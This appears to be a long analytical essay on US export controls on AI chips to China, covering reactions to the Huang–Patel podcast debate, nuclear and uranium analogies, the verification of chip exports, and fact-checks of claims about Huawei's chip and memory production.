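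Ball's remark is a reason for some caution about the overall verdict. If people who study AI policy face repercussions for opposing the controls, the many posts against Huang are weaker evidence than they seem. Mowshowitz replied that some debates look one-sided because one side has no good arguments, and that he would like to hear any that exist.

### Patel's performance

Patel received a lot of praise for being well prepared. Alec Stapp, who writes about technology policy, pointed to the moment when Patel answered Huang's figure for mainstream chips by comparing computing power. Stapp took this as proof that interviewers need some technical knowledge. ChinaTalk thought Patel won the debate on both substance and style.

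The complaints were mostly about tactics. Mowshowitz thought Patel relied too heavily on Mythos and should have given other reasons for wanting more computing power than a rival. ChinaTalk had a related doubt, that an advantage in hacking tends not to last because defenders learn to isolate their networks. One commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast page regretted that the conversation went in circles and wanted Patel to ask Huang whether he really thought that selling chips would not speed up Chinese AI at all. Huang would then have had to defend the claim or give it up. Patel did get something close to an admission, late and by accident, when Huang said "of course we're going to send them compute".

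### Those who took Huang's side

Kantrowitz compared the interview to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblot. He wrote that some people in the technology industry saw Huang valiantly making Nvidia's case against a needlessly hostile interviewer. Mowshowitz said the most serious defence he had seen came from Ed Elson, a business podcaster, but he thought Elson's own metaphors supported the opposite conclusion.

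An X user called teortaxes, whom ChinaTalk quoted at length, defended Huang's judgment more than his arguments. Teortaxes argued that Huang rose from cleaning toilets to running Nvidia by making good moves, without ever training himself in "consistent, defensible, lawyerly arguments", and that people who argue for a living therefore underrate him. The argument has some merit, since skill in debate is a poor guide to who is right. But Huang's record is in building a chip company, which is weaker evidence of his judgment about how a rival state would use the chips.

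Several people thought Huang had better arguments that he could not use in public. Kantrowitz suggested that American values are more likely to end up in AI models if the world builds them on Nvidia's technology. Huang could hardly say that with Beijing listening. It is not obvious how the chips would have this effect, because a Chinese lab decides how its model behaves whichever chips it uses. A reader of Mowshowitz's post made a more substantial argument, which neither Huang nor Patel had mentioned, that China has less reason to attack Taiwan if it can buy Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips.

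Ordinary readers were split too. One commenter at Tom's Hardware agreed that restricting sales was pointless and counterproductive, especially if AI is overrated. Another wouldn't say that Huang was wrong but found his conflict of interest hard to ignore. On Patel's site, someone parodied Huang's argument by replacing chips with radar, arguing that half the world's radar engineers are Chinese, so America should keep them building on Lockheed's systems. Another reader asked which side the parody was meant to support.

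Sriram Krishnan, whom Trump had appointed as an AI adviser, thought he could predict everyone's reaction from whether they expected the leading labs to reach human-level AI or beyond within a few years. Those who did would side with Patel, and the rest with Huang. One of Patel's listeners similarly said that Patel was right if the next few years were critical, and Huang was right if the contest would last for decades. Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed. They thought Mythos Preview already made computing power strategically important enough to defeat Huang's case, whatever people believed about future AI.

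## Is an AI chip like a nuclear weapon or enriched uranium?

Huang called Amodei's comparison lunacy and Patel's milder version lousy, but he hardly explained either judgment, and most of the commentary was about how well he had argued. To judge the comparisons themselves, it helps to separate three claims:

- An AI chip is like a finished nuclear weapon.
- An AI chip is like the material for a weapon, such as enriched uranium.
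- Selling a rival the means to threaten you is foolish, whoever makes the casing.

Taken literally, Amodei's comparison equates chips with nuclear weapons, while Patel's equates them with weapons material. But Amodei needs only the point about the casing to answer the people he was mocking, who defend chip sales as a way of spreading American technology.

The Boeing joke can't show that chips are dangerous. It works because nearly everyone already agrees that North Korea should not get more nuclear missiles. If the product were a tractor, a boast about American parts would be an ordinary argument for exports. So Amodei also has to show that chips are a scarce ingredient of something dangerous, and that the danger they add in China outweighs what the United States gains by selling them. This is a weak form of the claim about weapons material, and it can be true even if chips don't resemble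 warheads. Amodei made a similar case to Schneider in early 2025 without mentioning weapons. He said that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology, and almost nothing would stop them.

Amodei has also used milder comparisons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he chose cars, airplanes and drugs as the best analogy for regulating AI at its current stage. He thought the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps soon, but advised against writing rules for that yet. But in the section on geopolitics, he wrote that AI resets the whole game board "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so", and asked for tighter chip controls.

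The two positions are compatible if the nuclear comparison is a forecast. Chips sold today will still be running when stronger models arrive, so a government may want to restrict them before AI becomes as dangerous as nuclear weapons. But anyone who doubts the forecast can argue for selling chips by citing Amodei's view that today's AI is more like an airplane, since Boeing has sold airliners to China since the 1970s.

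### Chips, weapons and uranium compared

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, ordinary reactor fuel is 3 to 5%, and the uranium in a typical weapon is about 90%.

| | Nuclear weapon | Enriched uranium | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful uses | Practically none | Electricity, research, medical isotopes | Most of its uses |
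| Harm per unit | One can destroy a city | About 25 kg of uranium-235, highly enriched, is enough for a bomb; reactor fuel cannot explode like one | Negligible for one chip; the danger comes from many thousands together |
| Can the buyer make it alone? | China and North Korea both can | China and North Korea both can; most countries cannot | China makes weaker chips, in disputed numbers |
| Gradual or threshold? | The first few matter most | Threshold: enough for one bomb | Gradual |
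| Ease of detection | Few states have them, and intelligence agencies watch those closely | Gives off radiation; inspectors can measure the enrichment | Gives off no radiation; large data centres are visible from satellites |
| Obsolescence | Old designs still deter | Does not go out of date | Newer chips overtake it within a few years |
| Seller's control afterwards | Almost none | Inspections, and a veto over resale and further enrichment | Little by default; location checks and remote locks are possible |

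A chip differs from a weapon in almost every respect. Amodei estimates that what he fears would take millions of chips, so a single chip is less than a millionth of it. A hospital network in China could buy a thousand chips without changing the balance of power.

Enriched uranium is a closer match to an AI chip than a nuclear weapon is, but a country needs a threshold amount of it to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material, estimates that a first bomb might take 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nuclear weapons have binary value, since even the oldest and crudest one transforms a country's position. They say the value of AI rises continuously with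 its performance.

The uranium comparison helps Huang here. He had told Patel that China was already past the "threshold" of compute it would need to do harm. That would be a good reply if chips were like uranium, because a country with hundreds of warheads gains little from the material for one more, but it is a poor reply about chips because, as Patel said, any additional compute helps.

If danger grows by degrees, though, a limited sale does limited harm. The January rule lets a company ship to China up to half of what it has shipped to American users. That limit may be too generous, but a cap is a sensible way to control chips, whereas nobody would accept a similar cap on selling warheads to North Korea. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting lead. Amodei expects something close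 to that, so the disagreement over the analogy is partly about how far and how fast AI will advance.

Unlike uranium, chips also become outdated as newer ones outperform them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the computing and memory performance of Nvidia's chips as growing at impressive rates. A buyer who wants to stay near the frontier therefore has to keep buying, and a seller who regrets the trade can stop selling. Ending sales of nuclear weapons would not help much, because the weapons already sold would still be dangerous.

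### A chip is more like a centrifuge

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) set out the uranium comparison in detail two years before Patel used it. Miners dig up uranium ore and refine it into yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into low- or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models of low or high capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, so governments can monitor them.

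The paper notes that comparing chips to uranium is inexact, because uranium is the material being processed, while a chip processes data. It therefore compares a single chip to a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

If chips are like centrifuges, the analogy supports a different policy. Governments guard enrichment technology more closely than reactor fuel because a country with centrifuges can make its own bomb material. The counterpart of reactor fuel would be access to a finished model, or to computing that someone else controls. A supplier could sell that access to many countries while keeping the chips. Amodei took a similar position in February, when he told Patel he was willing to sell authoritarian countries the cures that AI discovers but not the chips or data centres. However, Anthropic also does not sell model access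 to companies under majority Chinese ownership.

### China and North Korea

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and North Korea in 2006, so the sale in Amodei's comparison, taken literally, would enlarge an existing arsenal. It sounds reckless mainly because the buyer is North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and is under United Nations sanctions. China, by contrast, is one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises and one of America's largest trading partners.

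China can already destroy American cities with nuclear weapons, so selling it AI chips would not be like giving a bomb to a country without one. The chips might still make cyberattacks cheaper for China or, on Amodei's more speculative account, weaken the American deterrent, and either could be serious.

North Korea and China also differ in what they could do with chips. Amodei wrote that North Korea has no significant AI industry, while China is second only to the United States. Chips are more dangerous in China because Chinese labs could use them to train leading models. But a ban on sales to China achieves less, because China is better able to make its own chips.

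### How countries trade enriched uranium

Patel told Huang that the United States does not want to send enriched uranium to other countries. That is wrong about enriched uranium in general. Most nuclear power stations run on it, and the United States exports low-enriched fuel, usually defined as containing less than 20% uranium-235. Uranium at or above that level is highly enriched, and American policy for decades has been to replace it in research reactors abroad and bring it home.

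Low-enriched fuel still needs careful handling because a buyer with centrifuges could enrich it further to make a bomb. Enriching uranium to 4% takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, since most of the unwanted material comes out early.

American law therefore attaches conditions. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States normally needs a cooperation agreement with the buyer's country before it can export reactor fuel, and Congress can block the agreement. The other government has to promise, among other things, that:

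- it will not use what it receives for explosives or any other military purpose;
- it will keep the material secure and allow safeguards on it, which in countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status must cover all of their peaceful nuclear work;
- it will not pass the material on, enrich it further or reprocess the used fuel without American consent.

The exporter also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts nearly 50 countries with such arrangements and says that these partners receive fuel but agree not to enrich. Most of the promises are narrower and restrict only what a country does with American-supplied uranium. Only a few partners, such as the United Arab Emirates, have renounced enrichment altogether.

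These rules grew out of a tacit partnership between two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more might have them by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. The partnership led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

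The United States has even allowed civil nuclear trade with China. The two governments signed a cooperation agreement in 1985 but did not implement it until 1998, because Congress wanted assurance that China was not helping other countries build weapons. A new agreement took effect in 2015. In 2007 China ordered four AP1000 reactors, along with the technology to build more, from Westinghouse, an American reactor maker then under Japanese ownership. The first began operating in 2018. That October the US Energy Department tightened its policy, citing Chinese efforts to divert civil nuclear technology to military use. It set a presumption of denial for newer reactor technology and for anything involving China General Nuclear, a state company under indictment in the United States, but could still approve some trade in older technology.

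The chip policy of January 2026 is much like this. It allows case-by-case sales of an older generation of chips and withholds the newest. Uranium trade is therefore a fairly good argument for selling chips under conditions, though a poor one for a total ban. Patel could answer that he meant highly enriched uranium. He and Huang would then have to argue about a better question than whether chips are like uranium, namely where an H200 falls between reactor fuel and bomb material.

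The reactor deal also gives some reason to doubt that selling chips would keep China dependent, as Huang hopes. Chinese companies later built their own version of the AP1000 and a larger reactor derived from it, so American technology did not lock them in, much as Patel said of Tesla and Apple. But the precedent is only partial, because China bought the designs along with the reactors, whereas Nvidia sells finished chips and keeps the designs.

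### What conditions could do for chips

The H200 rule already requires buyer screening, a volume cap and limits on remote users. Checking that buyers comply is harder than setting these requirements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ten methods that officials or companies could put into use within about a year. They cover where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for.

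A chip's location is its easiest property to check. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, cheap and not invasive, though it is of little use for chips still in a warehouse. On-site inspections are also effective but expensive. In a 2026 smuggling case, prosecutors alleged that the defendants had set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald would use the timing method continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

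Exporters can check the user by searching company filings for hidden owners. The authors rate this as moderately effective, but it works only as a screen before the sale. Exporters can check the use by comparing a customer's stated plans with its known business, which the authors rate as low in effectiveness. Auditors could also examine how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer. But Avellar and Grunewald discuss cloud access as something export regulations might cover in future, so the H200 rule controls remote users mainly through what the exporter has to certify.

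A location test is the easiest check to run, but the least useful for approved sales to China. It can help catch chips that smugglers move out of Malaysia or Singapore, and it can show that an H200 is still in the right Chinese city, but it cannot show whether the armed forces are using the chip there. If Chhabra is right that Chinese law can compel companies to help the military, even a correct list of users would not rule out military use.

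Uranium inspectors can test a sample to tell whether it is reactor fuel or close to bomb material. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no such line between peaceful and harmful systems, because a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Inspecting a chip would reveal even less about its use, since the same chip may run a translation service and a hacking tool on the same day.

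Unlike uranium, chips can be built with controls that still work after export. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a chip could need regular cryptographic permission to keep working, connect only to an approved list of other chips, or disable itself after crossing a border. The paper claims only that these features would reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain, not that they would be perfect.

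A Chinese customer might well refuse such a chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and the company denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese buyers have more reason to choose Huawei when an American seller keeps more control, so strict conditions would make sales safer but less effective at keeping Chinese developers on American technology.

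### Compute as the fissile material of AI

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, go furthest in applying nuclear policy to chips. They write that the aim should be "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." They argue that compute determines what AI can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield, and they report a correlation of more than 95% between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard tests. They would require a license for every sale of high-end chips, track each chip's location, and verify that owners scrap the old ones.

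Patel's uranium version resembles this proposal, but the purpose is different. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect China to remain an AI power and rely on deterrence to restrain it, since each side would know that the other could sabotage a bid for dominance. They hope that if the United States guards its chips like fissile material, China will do the same, because neither gains if terrorists get them. They do want officials to stop illegal shipments to China, but their reasoning supports keeping chips from North Korea much more clearly than it supports a total ban on sales to China.

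Sastry and colleagues argue more cautiously that chips are easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

They also describe the comparison's biggest weakness, which is that a trained model can be copied. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file can run it with far less compute than the training took. Nuclear weapons have no real equivalent, because a country that steals a bomb design still has to obtain the uranium. Chinese labs already publish many of their models, so chip controls can slow the creation of a dangerous model but do little to keep it in one country afterwards.

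US officials have tried to cover this gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how export controls spread from chips to weights and then to models, including a letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person anywhere. A government that controls finished models as well as chips is relying less on the uranium analogy, which implies that controlling the material is mostly enough.

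### The case against the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear comparison altogether. They describe AI as a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all", and they think nuclear-style policy distracts governments from AI's economic and military benefits. They note that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build a bomb, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

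They also deny that AI has an "excludable" input, one that suppliers can reliably withhold. Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China despite the controls, Chinese companies can learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a lab needs. They argue that the nuclear system works like an export cartel, and that a cartel fails if outsiders can get the product elsewhere.

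This account and Sastry and colleagues' point about single suppliers mostly concern different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Few companies can make the best chips today, and more will be able to later. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls may delay the spread of a capability without preventing it, and Amodei expects to delay China by a few years at most. So even strong supporters of chip controls do not expect them to last as long as nuclear controls have. Whether a delay is worth the lost sales depends on how the United States uses the time.

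Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, object to nonproliferation itself in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think restrictions become harder to enforce as capable models get cheaper, and that a society that relies on everyone obeying them is fragile. They would rather make society resilient, for example by using AI to find software flaws before attackers do. Huang suggested something similar when he told Patel about AI agents that guard other agents. But resilience and chip controls can work together, since giving defenders early access to a model like Mythos Preview helps only while attackers lack an equally good one.

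Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that chips resemble nuclear material in being dual-use, expensive, countable and dependent on a concentrated supply chain, but adds that border guards cannot use radiation to detect them. It finds another useful precedent in the treaty banning chemical weapons, which controls their ingredients. This may suit chips better than either nuclear comparison, because those ingredients often have large civilian markets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) still uses the word "non-proliferation" for chip export controls, but extends the idea to algorithms, data and models.

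The analogy may still be useful even where AI chips and nuclear weapons differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, while others study failures. One of these failures is relevant to Amodei's hope of negotiating with China from a stronger position. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, according to one account Hatz cites, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. A large American lead might therefore make China less willing to sign an agreement on AI.

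Nuclear history also offers examples of the kind of dialogue Huang called for but left vague. Klyman and Piliero recall that American experts shared the idea of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, with the Soviet Union. The two countries also agreed on how their ships should operate near each other, without limiting the ships themselves. Klyman and Piliero would like similar agreements on AI, but one of their models is the 2015 hacking pledge, which ChinaTalk had cited against Huang as a failure. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts who consider traditional arms control ill-suited to human-level AI. If an agreement needs verification, counting chips is one of the few practical ways to provide it, so serious dialogue could well lead to closer tracking of Nvidia's products.

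### Electricity and memory chips

Huang's best argument against the uranium comparison was that Patel's logic would also condemn microprocessors, memory and electricity. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) similarly criticises moving from the claim that compute is a practical bottleneck for AI research to treating it as "a proxy for weaponization risk". It argues that compute became the favoured target partly because it suits export controls, since officials can write a threshold, license a shipment and inspect a chip.

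Nuclear weapons also require steel and electricity, but no treaty restricts either. Governments focus on controlling fissile material because it is scarce, few people need it for anything else, and a country can't build a bomb without it. Electricity meets none of these criteria. Everyone uses it, and China has more of it than the United States, so an embargo would be both cruel and impossible.

AI chips fall in between. They have many peaceful uses, which counts against controlling them, but the best ones are scarce and few companies make them. China also wants more than it has, as Huang acknowledged when he said Chinese researchers were limited in compute.

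Memory is a worse example for Huang than electricity because the United States already draws the distinction he rejects. Besides the controls on memory-making technology that Patel mentioned, the Commerce Department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory itself to China in December 2024. Ordinary memory for laptops and phones could still be sold there. The two products use the same basic technology, but officials treated them differently because high-bandwidth memory is a bottleneck for AI.

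Patel's reply shows that controls on computer parts are normal, but they could still be unwise, since a government can restrict the wrong things. Huang claims that China can make such chips itself. If it can make enough of them at sufficient quality, that would weaken Amodei's case more than any flaw in the nuclear comparison.

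## Does China already have enough computing power? Huang's factual claims checked

Huang's case depends on China being able to manage without Nvidia, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports him on some points. China has enough AI chips to train a strong model, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a very large one entirely on domestic hardware. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Huang suggested, and it cannot get enough memory for them. While that shortage lasts, most of the computing power Nvidia sells in China would add to what Chinese factories supply rather than replace it.

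Researchers usually compare such totals in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. A chip that calculates half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or software, so it only roughly measures what a chip can do in practice.

### Training a model like Mythos Preview

Huang said Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on a "mundane" amount of computing power. He gave no figure, but it is possible to work out how large a training run China could support. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, published the week after the podcast, estimates China's total AI computing power at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

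Labs measure a training run in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes a lab gets 30% of that speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take about 20 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the government. A run ten times as large would take six and a half months. Both sizes are illustrative, not estimates for Mythos Preview.

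A lab also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that the final run may use a fifth or less of a lab's total. On that basis, the larger run would require a programme with about 270,000 H100s for a year, or roughly a tenth of China's total computing power.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that Western commentators have described as frontier-class, suggests that much less computing power can be enough. Cunningham estimates that its main training run used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, assuming that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did for its own model.

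Huang is probably right that China could train a model like Mythos Preview, though only Anthropic's own figures could confirm how much computing power that takes. It would not be easy, because China's chips are spread among competing companies. ChinaTalk argues that these companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American lab does. Many of the chips are Nvidia's, bought legally or smuggled in, so if China already has enough computing power, Nvidia's products are part of the reason. Even if China can train such a model, it may not have enough computing power to run a million copies of it, which was Patel's other worry.

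### Sixty per cent of mainstream chips

Huang's claim that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips has almost nothing to do with AI, whether or not the figure is right. ChinaTalk guesses that the figure comes from a 2024 projection by Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, about new Chinese factories for older kinds of chip. These chips are typically made with processes of 28 nm or larger and control washing machines, car engines and industrial motors.

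ChinaTalk calculates that one Blackwell chip does about 20,000 times as much arithmetic as a typical car microcontroller, so matching 100,000 Blackwells would take two billion microcontrollers. The calculation seems to use a speed for Blackwell that is about twice too high. Correcting it would cut the number to about one billion, but those would still be useless because nobody could link them into one machine.

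### Are 7 nm chips "essentially Hopper"?

Huang equated Hopper with China's 7 nm chips, presumably meaning that they perform about equally well, but Hopper is not a 7 nm chip. According to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, Huawei uses an enhanced 7 nm process, while Nvidia uses TSMC's more advanced 4 nm processes.

The table compares the H200, the Hopper chip that the United States cleared for China, with Huawei's two current generations. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR by early 2026 and scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of that year. Chips calculate faster but less precisely when each number takes up fewer bits.

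| | Nvidia H200 | Huawei Ascend 910C | Huawei Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 989 | about 780 | about 500 |
| 8-bit floating-point speed | 1,979 | no direct support | 1,000 |
| 4-bit floating-point speed | no direct support | no direct support | 2,000 |
| Memory | 141 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB (PR), 144 GB (DT) |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 (PR), 4.0 (DT) |
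| Power | 700 W for the chip alone | about 1,400 W, including its share of the wider system | DT: about a third of the 910C's energy for the same output |

The Huawei figures come from Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and Cunningham. The 910C's 16-bit speed is inferred from Epoch AI's production totals, and the 950's is calculated as half its 8-bit speed. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so it calculates at the same rate.

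With 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek uses for training, the Ascend 950 is half as fast as Hopper. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. With 4-bit numbers, which Hopper does not handle directly, the 950 matches the H200's 8-bit speed. The 950DT has nearly as much memory bandwidth as the H200. Cunningham estimates that it uses about as much energy to produce each token (a word fragment) as Nvidia's much newer GB300.

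Huang's description therefore fits the 950DT fairly well for running models but overstates its training speed by about a factor of two. The 950DT was also months away when he spoke. The 950PR, already in production, has only a third of the H200's memory bandwidth.

The 910C also counts against Huang's statement that an AI chip is something the Chinese "can make themselves". A teardown cited by Epoch AI found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company before it was stopped.

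Patel erred in the other direction, understating the 910C when he said it had a third to a half of the H200's speed, bandwidth or memory. On paper, the 910C has about 80% of the H200's 16-bit speed, two-thirds of its bandwidth and nine-tenths of its memory. His ratio is about right only for 8-bit floating-point work, which the 910C has to run in its slower 16-bit mode.

In practice, Patel may have been closer. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as either a 910C or a 950DT, after allowing for failures and communication delays. A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H200, so if labs use both Nvidia chips equally well, an H200 does the training work of three or four 910Cs. Huang replied that Chinese companies "use twice as many", but that would not quite make up the difference.

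### Did Huawei ship "millions"?

Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, far more than Anthropic has. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million in 2026. All Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

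Huang may have been thinking of dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report, says Huawei planned to raise output to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, including some it already had in stock. Each 910C contains two dies, so that would be enough for at most 800,000 910Cs.

Others in the dispute made less accurate claims. The US officials who supported selling the H200 expected that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, while Epoch AI estimates 430,000. Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that the American side probably produced about a hundred times as many chips as China. In 2025 Nvidia outsold Huawei by less than six to one, and adding the chips that Google and Amazon design would not bring the ratio near a hundred.

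Chip counts also don't show how powerful each chip is. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 2026 output into 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's into 23 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the computing power Huawei was expected to produce all year. Anthropic is only one of the users of those TPUs.

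### Enough processors, not enough memory

Huang said the Chinese had "plenty of logic", meaning processor dies, and plenty of HBM2 memory. He was mostly right about the dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that by the end of 2025, advanced capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would no longer limit production of Huawei's Ascend chips. The report estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies.

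SMIC still wastes more of each wafer than TSMC does. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei is adding two factories of its own.

Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by asking where the memory for each chip could come from.

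| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, which Chinese companies can make |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or saved by smuggling in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The HBM2 that Huang called plentiful was largely made by Samsung. It was left over from about 13 million memory stacks that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the controls took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

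Later reports point to a worsening shortage. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) described sharp price rises at Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon in September. Huawei's price for a 950DT card had risen 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). By November, Huawei was telling some customers to find their own memory, according to an investigation by The Information cited in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026).

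Late that month, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without naming the supplier. If Downing is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high.

Chinese memory production should grow quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from domestic suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia will pair each gigabyte with much more computing power, so with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

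Chinese factories will probably move beyond 7 nm, as Huang predicted, but not far beyond it this decade. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm by 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors into the same area, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to do the same with 1.6 nm technology in 2028.

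### A tenth or a hundredth?

Patel estimated that Chinese factories can produce a tenth of the computing power the United States has, but this confuses annual production with accumulated computing power. A tenth is a reasonable approximation for the ratio of the two countries' accumulated totals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one.

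The gap looks wider when measured by ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, a figure that excludes smuggled chips. Patel was too generous to China on new production, since Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Huang's own figure was much less accurate. He told Patel that the United States had "100x more" computing power than anywhere else, which overstates its lead over China more than tenfold. The claim also hurt his case, because a country with a hundredth of America's computing power would have far more to gain from buying Nvidia's chips.

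### More chips and cheap electricity

Huang argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has the electricity. Huawei has shown that this can work in a single system, the CloudMatrix 384. Its larger number of chips more than makes up for the weakness of each one, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

ChinaTalk objects that weak chips have to exchange data more often and that links between chips are much slower than memory. In a group of eight Nvidia B200s, the combined memory can deliver 64 terabytes a second, while the links carry 14.4. As a lab adds chips, the chips spend more time waiting for each other, until adding more contributes nothing. ChinaTalk also rejects Huang's claim that Huawei's networking can make up for slow memory, because no outside link can supply a processor with data as fast as its own memory can.

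Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in its next system, but not all of them will be able to communicate at full speed at once. Epoch AI thinks good software could keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. That would suit models with many "experts", only a few of which work on each token. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system will perform.

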